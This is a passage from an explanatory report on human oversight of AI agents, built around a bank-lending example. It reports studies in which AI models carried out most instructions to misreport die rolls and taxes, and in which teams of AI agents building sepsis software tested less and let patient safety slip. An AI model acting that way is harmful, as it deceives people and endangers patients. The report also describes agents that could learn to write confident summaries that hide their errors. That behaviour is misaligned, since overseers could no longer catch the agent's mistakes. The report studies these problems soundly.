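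Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train it on those approvals. If tired officers approve files that come with short, confident summaries, the agent could learn to write more such summaries, which would make its mistakes even harder to spot.

Their proposed remedies fall into six groups, which the lending team could apply as follows.

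| Type of remedy | Example in the lending team |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The officer records her own view before she sees the agent's |
| Decision design | She reviews related steps together, and software checks whatever needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | The manager plants known errors in test files to see whether she catches them |
| Training and exercises | She regularly assesses files without the agent |
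| Workload and scheduling | Officers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role design | Reviewers know the work and gain nothing from approving it |

The bank could estimate *c* by planting errors and *w* by rechecking some of the officer's corrections. It could then find out whether her review reduces errors. But a manager could use the same data to spy on her or rank her against her colleagues, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too heavily on AI.

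One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but not why people couldn't learn to do it. Their evidence of lasting damage is also uneven. It includes research on lost skills, but also programmers' own reports and an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. None of this shows how quickly a loan officer's judgement would deteriorate, but most of the remedies require few resources and are worth trying anyway.

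### Green's objection to oversight policies

The political stakes are higher when governments use human oversight to justify an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a dubious tool by pointing to the person who checks it. If the tool then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

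A bank asked about its rule on gaps in income could do the same by replying that an officer reviews every refusal. That reply might reassure people without the bank changing the rule or showing how often officers notice that illness caused a gap.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This process would be slow, and some useful systems might never be approved. Green's argument shows why adding a human reviewer is a poor substitute for fixing a flawed system. It doesn't show that the system would do less harm without the reviewer, who may catch some of its errors.

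### Dividing the work of reading mammograms

Breast-cancer screening provides some of the evidence that Green wants. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary or AI-supported screening. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as in ordinary screening. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Radiologists still decided which women to call back for more tests.

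AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and caused no more false alarms. The remaining cancers came to light between screenings. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in the number of readings. The number falls when fewer mammograms get a second reading. If two radiologists read every one of 1,000 mammograms, they do 2,000 readings. If only a tenth of the mammograms get a second reading, the total falls to 1,100.

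The most likely explanation for the better results is that the new arrangement put human attention where it was most useful. In ordinary screening, the second radiologist spends as much time on images that almost certainly show nothing as on the most worrying ones. The risk score also showed radiologists which images needed special care, and the marks may have helped them find small tumours. But in the study of 50 readers, marks made the most skilled readers worse at finding difficult cancers, so how the Swedish clinics divided the work may have mattered more than the marks. The trial tested the division of work, the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't separate their effects.

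The study also did not test the AI system alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists' final say improved on what the system would have decided. It does show that one or two radiologists with AI can do better than two without it. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance, so it is also uncertain how many women avoided a later diagnosis because of the extra detection.

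The bank could divide the work the same way, with one officer reading most of the agent's proposed refusals and two reading those most likely to be mistaken. It would have more trouble finding out whether this worked, because a lender rarely learns that a refused baker would have repaid, while later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers that radiologists miss. An agent that doesn't understand gaps in income might also send the baker's file to one officer when two should read it.

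Humans and AI can also divide the work in other ways. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) cites research by Dai and Singh on when doctors should use AI. That research favours using AI to screen low-risk patients first and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients after a specialist has seen them. For some patients in between, where uncertainty is greatest, doctors do better without AI. The paper itself proposes that AI act as a critic in complex, high-risk decisions. The officer would draft her decision on the baker's loan, and the agent would then look for weaknesses in it. She would have to form her own view first, which the analysts with the coding agent apparently seldom did.

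### What a real final say requires

The officer needs enough time to reach her own conclusion, which may differ from the agent's. If the baker's file takes 20 minutes to read and her queue allows five, she can check only whether the agent's summary makes sense. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less of the test so that they could break the task down and check the agent's work. A bank that judged officers by the number of files they closed would therefore rank careful officers below those who delegated more.

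She also needs information that the agent's summary leaves out, and she may not think to ask for it. In one experiment described by Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, participants considered a loan that an AI system had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They could pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. The researchers concluded that people ask for too few explanations because they don't foresee how useful an explanation will be combined with what they already know. An officer who knows about the baker's illness can use that knowledge only if she learns that the agent marked the baker down for the gap.

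Explanations can backfire, though. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that evaluators screening entries to a competition for social projects made better decisions when they saw AI recommendations without explanations. When the recommendations came with a written rationale, the evaluators followed them more often but did no better. However, the 2026 analysis of generative AI found that people gained more from systems that gave explanations. The effect may depend on what the explanation contains. The officer can check a statement such as "Income was zero from March to June", but a persuasive paragraph about the baker's weak prospects mostly gives her a reason to agree.

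She also needs skill, which she can keep only by assessing some applications herself, including ordinary ones. But the estate agents and causal-inference specialists were skilled and still followed the number or argument they were shown. Writing down her own view before seeing the AI agent's recommendation would give her something to compare it with.

Finally, the officer must be able to overrule the agent without being punished for it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece by a technology executive, warns that oversight becomes a formality if managers have to defend every departure from an algorithm's recommendation. If the officer approves the baker's loan against the agent's advice and the baker defaults, everyone can see that the decision was hers. But probably nobody will ever know if she follows the agent and refuses a baker who would have repaid.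 She can therefore protect her career by agreeing with the agent even when she thinks it is wrong. To remove that incentive, the bank would have to ask for her reasons whether she agrees or disagrees, and judge her on whether they were sound at the time, even if the loan later goes bad.

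## Who is held responsible when a mixed team does wrong

Following the agent's advice may not protect the officer if the advice turns out to be discriminatory. Suppose an audit finds that the lending team has refused many applicants with disabilities who could have repaid their loans. The agent marked them down for gaps in income during illness, under a rule the manager wrote, and officers signed the refusals. The baker was one of these applicants.

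Some studies show whom observers blame when a mixed team does wrong, and others show how responsible the team's members feel. Neither kind of study settles who *ought* to be held responsible, because observers can blame the wrong person, and a team member can feel guilty about something she couldn't have prevented.

### Blame in a lending team

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or another employee. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, but the story didn't reveal which of the two had caused it. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score put more of it on the first employee. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

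| Experiment | What the team did | Who the employee was | Score with an AI teammate | Score with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified clients' finances | Someone else | about 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Put wrong numbers on files | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 (296 people) | Lent more than clients could repay | The participant | 59 | 48 |
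| 4 (601 people) | Discriminated against applicants | The participant | 56 | 45 |
| 4 | Discriminated against applicants | Someone else | 64 | 55 |

On average, participants assigned the employee about 10 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. In the fourth experiment, participants assigned less responsibility to themselves than to someone else, as people usually do, but they still assigned themselves more when their teammate was AI. Participants in the first experiment still assigned the AI system slightly more than half of the responsibility, though they assigned more to a human colleague.

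Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI system as less autonomous. It follows instructions within a narrow role, so the employee seems to be the one who could have decided otherwise. In the second experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point difference between the two kinds of team. However, participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that fit their earlier answers.

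The researchers also tested two rival explanations and found support for neither. The first was that working with AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, so they claim responsibility to feel important. But an AI teammate didn't make participants feel significantly more threatened, and those who did feel threatened took on less responsibility. The second was that people excuse an AI system because it lacks a mind. Participants did think the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

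An AI system's apparent mind may still affect how much people blame it. *It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* reports that people blamed an AI system more when the researchers made it seem to have a mind, partly by naming it Tony and describing it as "a fun-loving guy who likes to play guitar". Nyilasy and colleagues measured how much of a mind people saw in the system in their study but didn't vary it. A bank that gives its agent a charming personality might therefore divert some blame from itself.

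The lending experiments were also limited because they used imaginary cases, the researchers didn't preregister them, and the scale left out the manager, the vendor and the bank. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that adding a developer to a story lowered people's ratings of the human user but hardly changed their judgements of the AI system. The officer might likewise get less blame if people could also blame the vendor.

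Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the right answer, since the story gave no evidence against either teammate. That is reasonable for two employees, but anyone who thinks machines can't bear responsibility, a premise of the argument for responsibility gaps, has a reason to give the person more than half. Some of the 10 points may reflect this belief about machines rather than a mistake about the employee.

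People who first blame an AI system can also shift that blame to its user or to the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a leaked manuscript. At first, 36% assigned some fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that it wasn't a legal person and couldn't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The AI system's share moved to its user or to the victim in 27% to 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how the researchers calculated it. That range is too wide to show how common the problem is, but the baker has reason to worry, because people might fault them for not explaining the gap in income on the form.

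### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little control over it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. When its angle became extreme, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to lower the nose, the warning came back. Neither pilot could tell from the controls what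 the other was doing.

News reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but she argues that designers and managers had shaped the situation in which they made them, while US regulations still made the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft that software flew most of the time.

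The lending experiments partly support the idea of a moral crumple zone, since they show that people assign more responsibility to someone who works with AI. But a moral crumple zone also requires that the person had little control, and the stories didn't make clear how much control the employee had. Participants also had no way to blame managers or designers, so the experiments couldn't show whether blaming the employee protects them.

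Another experiment suggests that people take a lack of control into account when they know about it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating information. In one version, AI only searched and organised documents for a human reviewer. In another, it drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. Participants' ratings of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 and then 3.87 on a seven-point scale, while their ratings of the AI system's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then 4.76. The versions differed in several ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of control, but it does count against the idea that people always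 blame the nearest human more as AI takes over the work.

The most likely explanation that reconciles these findings is that people assume an employee had control unless someone tells them otherwise. This would also explain why Elish expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident, when little is known. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first. By then, inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer.

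Early reports about the lending team would probably focus on the officers who signed the refusals. An inquiry might later find that the officers had five minutes per file and couldn't see how the agent handled illness, but by then an officer might have lost her job.

### How responsible the officer feels

The officer's own sense of responsibility may depend on whether she has a choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. An AI system could block actions it deemed unsafe, so participants had six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last situation, every available action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

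People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but there was no significant difference among the latter three groups. A loan officer who can choose between refusing the baker and offering a smaller loan may therefore feel about as responsible as one with more options, even if the agent has left out the best option.

People also made better decisions when restricted to one action, but not when left with two or four. If a bank added a second option that no sensible person would pick, the officer would feel more responsible but have no more control over the loan. Faas and colleagues warn that such pseudo-choices could turn overseers into scapegoats.

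### Asking a machine to cheat

Delegating to AI can also make it easier to cause a wrong without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), using a common measure of cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by inflating the numbers. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

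| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported them | about 95% |
| The participant wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| The participant chose examples for the machine to learn from | about 50% |
| The participant set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The results were similar in a second study, where participants could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, but they can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie.

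The 15% figure makes the dial look somewhat worse than it was, because the researchers counted only full accuracy, one of seven settings, as honest. Even a slight turn towards profit counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead, so the strict scoring can't explain the whole effect.

The researchers also had people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. In the die-roll task, they found no evidence that people asked AI agents to cheat more than they asked human agents to, but the AI agents obeyed far more often. Across this task and another about tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An explicit ban on misreporting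 reduced this considerably. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. The findings about vague instructions concern people, so they are less likely to be outdated.

A manager who would never write "refuse people who have been ill" could tell the agent to minimise defaults and get much the same result. She wouldn't need to reason badly about right and wrong, because the instruction wouldn't raise the question. An officer given the explicit rule might have objected. But participants in the study who turned the dial to profit could tell that they were inviting false reports, whereas minimising defaults is a legitimate aim for a bank. The study gives the manager a reason to check what the agent does with her instruction, but it isn't evidence that she meant to discriminate.

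### When everyone has a small part

The lending agent might be several agents, with one collecting documents, one calculating income and one ranking applicants. Each could follow its instructions while none checked whether the bank was refusing people with disabilities unusually often.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found this kind of failure in all-AI teams. In one task, an AI project manager and eight AI programmers built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

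Teams generally gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, software built by teams caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than software built by one agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was between 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's general ability is therefore a poor guide to how safely a team of its copies will behave.

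To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read the agents' records. In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the complete software less often than single agents. They were also less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem if they found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the tendency of bystanders to leave an emergency to one another. It explained the gap less well in the news task. Colleagues of Google's Team Agent did something similar when they ignored requests for help because the agent had already replied.

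The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the project manager publish a document of safety requirements for the whole system. Either measure alone helped less consistently. The lead had to test the complete software and could change any file. The document didn't make agents test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. In the sepsis task, neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

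The study included only Claude models, so it is weak evidence about how human officers would behave. It still suggests that a bank with several agents would be sensible to have someone test the outcome of the whole process and to give that person the power to change any part of it.

### Whether the bank itself is culpable

If the officer, the manager and the vendor's engineers each made a small mistake, perhaps none of them deserves enough blame to match the harm. Philosophers have proposed that an organisation can then be culpable as a group. Storrs-Fox's example in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* is Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products. Many people contributed, some only slightly, but on this view the British state was fully culpable.

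It is less clear whether this works for an organisation that includes AI agents. People don't hold a dog morally guilty for dirtying a carpet, because it can't grasp moral matters. An organisation can grasp them through its human members, who can recognise that it is acting wrongly and change what it does. Storrs-Fox thinks current AI systems lack this ability. A mixed organisation would still have it through its remaining people, but would be culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that ability to the action. This requires humans to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

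If the manager received monthly figures on refusals and could suspend the rule about gaps in income, the bank could have recognised and stopped the discrimination, so it is plausibly culpable for the refusals. If the agent refused people and nobody at the bank could have noticed, the bank might not be culpable, however unjust the refusals were.

That seems to reward a bank for keeping its staff ignorant. But the bank could still be culpable for setting up the team this way, just as Königs blames an engineer who doesn't try to anticipate a vehicle's risks. Storrs-Fox similarly concludes that regulators and company leaders should make sure humans are in the right places.

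Storrs-Fox doubts that the bank's human members can be blamed as a group of their own, because they may not form a group that can act. The left-handed employees of a company don't have shared goals just because they are all left-handed, and replacing the right-handed employees with AI wouldn't give them any. Similarly, the officer, the manager and the vendor's engineers might never work together except through the agent.

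*Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the different view that AI systems might be responsible agents under certain conditions, much as corporations might. If the lending agent met those conditions, it could share the blame for the refusals, but the applicants would still need someone to reopen their files and pay for their losses.

### What the team owes the people it refused

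Blame concerns what has already happened, but Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues argue in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that we should pay more attention to the future duties of members of human–AI teams. The members of the lending team may lack the knowledge and control that individual responsibility usually requires. Shared responsibility usually requires people to see themselves as a group, intend the outcome together and contribute to it. The team may not meet those conditions either, since its discrimination could result from how a rule, a model and a rushed review interact, without anyone intending it.

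They propose a relational form of responsibility that names the person to whom it is owed:

*P* is responsible to *Q* for *X* if *P* owes it to *Q* to see to it that *X*.

In the lending team, the officer owes it to the baker to explain the refusal truthfully and reopen the file. The manager owes it to future applicants to change the rule and compare refusal rates for people with and without disabilities, and she owes the officers enough time and information to do their part. The vendor owes it to the bank to disclose what it knows about the model's weaknesses. These duties apply even if nobody is to blame for the original refusals, so the bank can't postpone them until it has decided who is at fault.

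The formula doesn't show where the duties come from or what to do when they conflict. The bank has to work those out from its promises, its relationships with customers and the law. Applicants may also want more than the formula offers. The baker, for example, might reasonably ask for compensation and an admission of fault as well as a better system. Lyreskog and colleagues give blame a smaller role because they think it is neither necessary nor sufficient for building good relationships. But a definite duty makes it easier to blame someone for neglecting it. If the manager owed applicants a yearly check for discrimination and skipped it, she is at fault in a way that an officer with no access to the figures isn't.

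The law may also divide fault between organisations. Nguyen and colleagues point to a 2026 Colorado law that does this in discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions. It holds a system's developer and the organisation that uses it each responsible in proportion to its fault. Such a rule gives the vendor a reason to fix its model and the bank a reason to test it, without making the officer the main target.

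### Naming a responsible person

Suppose the officer used to split doubtful files equally with a colleague and decided each of hers herself. She now works with the agent and signs every file, but has time to read only a tenth of them properly. Her control has fallen from about half of the decisions to a tenth, but an outsider who doesn't know this may think it has risen. Her former colleague could have refused to follow a bad rule, whereas the agent seems to have been following orders, so she looks like the only one who could have stopped the discrimination. People may therefore blame her more even though she controls fewer decisions, because they judge how free she *seems* to have been, and her signature on every file suggests that she was free to decide.

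It is therefore risky to name the officer as responsible for every decision, because the public would know whom to blame but she would be no better able to prevent harm. Naming nobody is also dangerous, because each member of the team may leave the problem to someone else. The safety lead in the sepsis task was useful because it had the job of testing the whole system and the power to change it.

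The manager is a better choice for the lending team, provided she can see refusal rates by group, suspend the rule and have officers reopen old files. She should accept the role before the agent starts work, while she can still refuse it or ask for more staff. If the vendor won't let her test how its model treats illness, she lacks the control the role requires, and the bank should either get that access or stop using the model for these decisions.

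The officer can still be the one who explains a refusal to the baker, as long as the bank doesn't treat that as an admission of guilt. The bank should record what she could see, how long she had and which parts of the decision she could change. If an audit later finds discrimination, investigators could use the record to judge her by the control she actually had.

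## Whether efficiency goals crowd out care and accountability

An officer usually has only five minutes for a file because somebody decided how many files she should close. Suppose the bank is pleased with its agent and doubles the number of decisions it expects from each officer. A few months later, officers are phoning half as many refused applicants. The manager may have decided that faster answers were worth fewer calls, which would be a trade-off that people could debate. But if nobody decided this, and the calls dwindled because everyone was thinking about the target, that would be crowding out, in which one reason for acting, or people's attention to it, weakens when someone introduces or rewards another.

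An officer with 20 minutes to spare can phone the baker or close another file. Roughly, she will phone if

*v* > *b*

where *v* is how much the call matters to her and *b* is what she gains from closing the file. Calls can become rare because *v* falls, because *b* rises, or because she never has 20 minutes to spare. Working with AI might also change what she and her manager think the bank owes applicants in the first place. The evidence for each of these is different, and so is what the bank could do about it.

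### When a price replaces a duty

The best-known evidence that money can weaken a sense of duty comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, which closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals at ten centres for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres began to fine parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was 10 shekels per child (a little under $3), when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

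| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | With the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. One explanation is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a patient teacher, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't require any change in parents' consciences. The contract didn't specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The fine would then have shown them that the worst penalty was 10 shekels. The researchers say they can't rule out either explanation.

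They also describe an experiment in which people received 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. The experiment had no penalty for people to learn about, so the result fits better with the idea that mentioning a payment changes how people see a task.

*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) followed up by tracking individual families. Lateness rose again in the centres with a fine, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. If guilt had been holding parents back, one might expect the biggest change among the punctual ones, although families who were often late may have had more use for the extra time. The effect is also less certain than its fame suggests. When other researchers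 described a similar day-care centre in an online survey, respondents said a fine would make them *more* punctual, and this improvement disappeared when the fine was removed, although people may be poor judges of what they would do.

The day-care study is an imperfect guide to targets at work. The parents were customers, and the fine put a price on what they were doing wrong, whereas a target for closed files doesn't put a price on neglecting the baker. A closer parallel would be a bank that took $5 from an officer's bonus for every refused applicant she failed to phone. She might come to see the $5 as the cost of skipping a call, and stop feeling that she had let anyone down. The study gives the bank a good reason to avoid small penalties of that kind, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a demanding target makes officers care less.

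### When only some of the work counts

Officers could care about the baker as much as ever (*v* is unchanged) and still stop phoning, because the bank counts closed files but not calls, which raises *b*.

The closest thing to a test of this comes from a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineering productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have become part of the product). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

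The developers don't seem to have cheated. They could have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, but the median change grew from 35 lines of code to 61. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. Even so, the target didn't measure a large change in how the company checked its code.

| Share of proposed changes | Before AI use took off | By April 2026 |
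|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated reviewer checked the change | 19% | 84% |

The study doesn't show that the target caused these changes. Output rose by only about 10% around the date of the announcement. Most of the gain that the researchers could trace to individuals came as developers started using AI and then used it more, which some of them might have done anyway. The shift in reviewing also reached everyone at about the same time, so there was no group of developers without a target for comparison. The study does show that a company can honestly meet a target and miss what else has changed if it looks only at the target.

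He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how many changes people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the target for output. That should help, but a target for the number of comments may mostly lead people to write more comments without reviewing more thoroughly. Similarly, a bank that required staff to log a call to every refused applicant might find that they had often left a voicemail instead of speaking to the applicant.

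### When there is too much to check

A simpler explanation for the drop in human review is that people ran out of time. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes proposed before the target, about 310 were proposed later. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so the total amount of careful reviewing increased. But the number of changes that no person reviewed also rose, from about 11 to about 99.

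A study by He and colleagues found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. An officer whose queue doubles might similarly give her usual attention to the same few difficult files and approve the rest with little scrutiny.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same pattern in code from 224 organisations. People reviewed changes made with AI less often than other changes, with a typical gap of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI and to 46% for other changes. The drop for other changes suggests that reviewers also had less attention left for their colleagues' own work, unless many of those changes contained AI-written code that the researchers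 couldn't detect.

It is harder to establish whether thinner review did any harm. At the company with the target, the share of changes that undid previously merged ones stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow a change labelled as AI-written with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against harm, since reverts should have risen if reviewers had been letting through code that quickly broke the product. Much of the old reviewing may also have caught very little, in which case the company lost less than the percentages suggest.

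But the revert rate misses some faults, because developers revert a change only after someone has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is easier than repairing it. The rate therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. The number of reverts can also grow when the rate doesn't. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level while all changes rose to about 1.8 times, so developers were undoing more changes than before. Besides catching faults, review means that someone other than the author knows what the code does and can answer for it, which a revert rate can't measure.

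The bank could make the same mistake if the manager judged standards by how often officers reverse a refusal on appeal. That rate could stay at 2% after the target doubled, or even fall, *because* the bank was treating people worse. The baker can only appeal after learning what went wrong, and as explanations get shorter, fewer applicants will know that they have grounds. A better check would be to reread a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody complained about.

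Giving officers their time back might not be enough, because habits formed while working at speed can persist. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments, in which systems that gave people direct answers, rather than helping them deliberate, were associated with heavier reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola thinks the workplace makes this worse, because deferring to the system is sensible for an officer who is short of time and whose superiors approve of following it. His article is a policy argument and gives no figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

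If direct answers are the problem, the agent could show officers its evidence without its verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a similar approach with people checking facts. When the AI system's judgement was correct, people who saw only the evidence it had gathered were right 79% of the time, compared with a baseline of 71%. When its judgement was wrong, they did about as well as the baseline (64% against 62%). Versions that seemed to encourage over-reliance helped more when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The test covered only cases where the system had low confidence, which are the ones an agent should pass to an officer anyway. However, officers would take longer to read the baker's bank statements than to read a verdict of "refuse", and a bank that has just doubled its target may not want to pay for the extra time.

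### When managers apply two sets of standards

*The Dark Side of Managing Human–AI Collaborations*, by He, Ni and colleagues, argues that running a mixed team can change a manager's morals. A manager of people is used to thinking about fairness and empathy. When she also manages AI systems, she has to think about efficiency and accuracy, and she switches between these concerns all day. According to the researchers' theory, she may come to believe that moral rules depend on the situation, a view known as moral relativism, and then find it easier to break them.

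The researchers tested this in four studies in the United States and China, including experiments and a field survey in several waves. *Beyond Efficiency*, their own summary published by the Journal of Management Studies, reports consistent support for the theory. The effect was weaker in managers with a high need for cognitive closure (a strong preference for clear and definite answers).

A related paper found something similar among ordinary employees. Zhao, He and Guan (2026) link using AI at work to moral relativism, and moral relativism to misconduct and greater tolerance of misconduct by others. Shenzhen University's *Assistant Professor He Guohua Publishes Groundbreaking AI Ethics Research* (2025) describes the evidence as two experiments and a three-wave survey, and reports that the effect was stronger in people with a weaker moral identity, for whom being a good person is less central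 to how they see themselves. Two of the researchers worked on both papers, so the second is only partly independent support for the first.

The same pattern appeared in experiments and workplaces, and in two countries, which is better evidence than a single survey would be. But the summary gives only the direction of the effects. A statistically reliable effect could still be too small to matter to a bank, and its seriousness depends heavily on whether "unethical behaviour" means padding an expense claim or hiding discrimination from an auditor.

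The explanation is also open to doubt. Managers had to balance fairness against efficiency long before they managed AI systems. Accuracy also matters morally, whether a person or a machine decides, since the baker can lose a shop through an inaccurate refusal. A manager who judges the agent by its error rate and an officer by how she treats people might be applying one principle to both, that each should do its job well. To show that AI loosens the manager's standards, researchers would need to compare her with managers who handle equally varied work without it.

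The die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest a less dramatic route to the same misconduct, since people cheated more when they could set a machine a vague goal. When participants could choose whether to delegate, about half did, whichever way they had to instruct the machine. The researchers had expected more people to delegate when vague instructions made cheating easier, so people apparently weren't looking for a way to cheat. If the same holds for managers, the bank should worry more about how vaguely its manager can instruct the agent than about her philosophy.

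*Beyond Efficiency* recommends considering a manager's need for closure when choosing who will lead a mixed team. This seems unwise on present evidence, because a manager who likes definite answers may hold on to her principles but may also be quick to accept the agent's ranking. The paper also recommends making managers explain AI-assisted decisions in sensitive cases and specifying who is responsible for the results. These recommendations are worth following whether or not the theory is right.

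### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government automates a crude rule to save money. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

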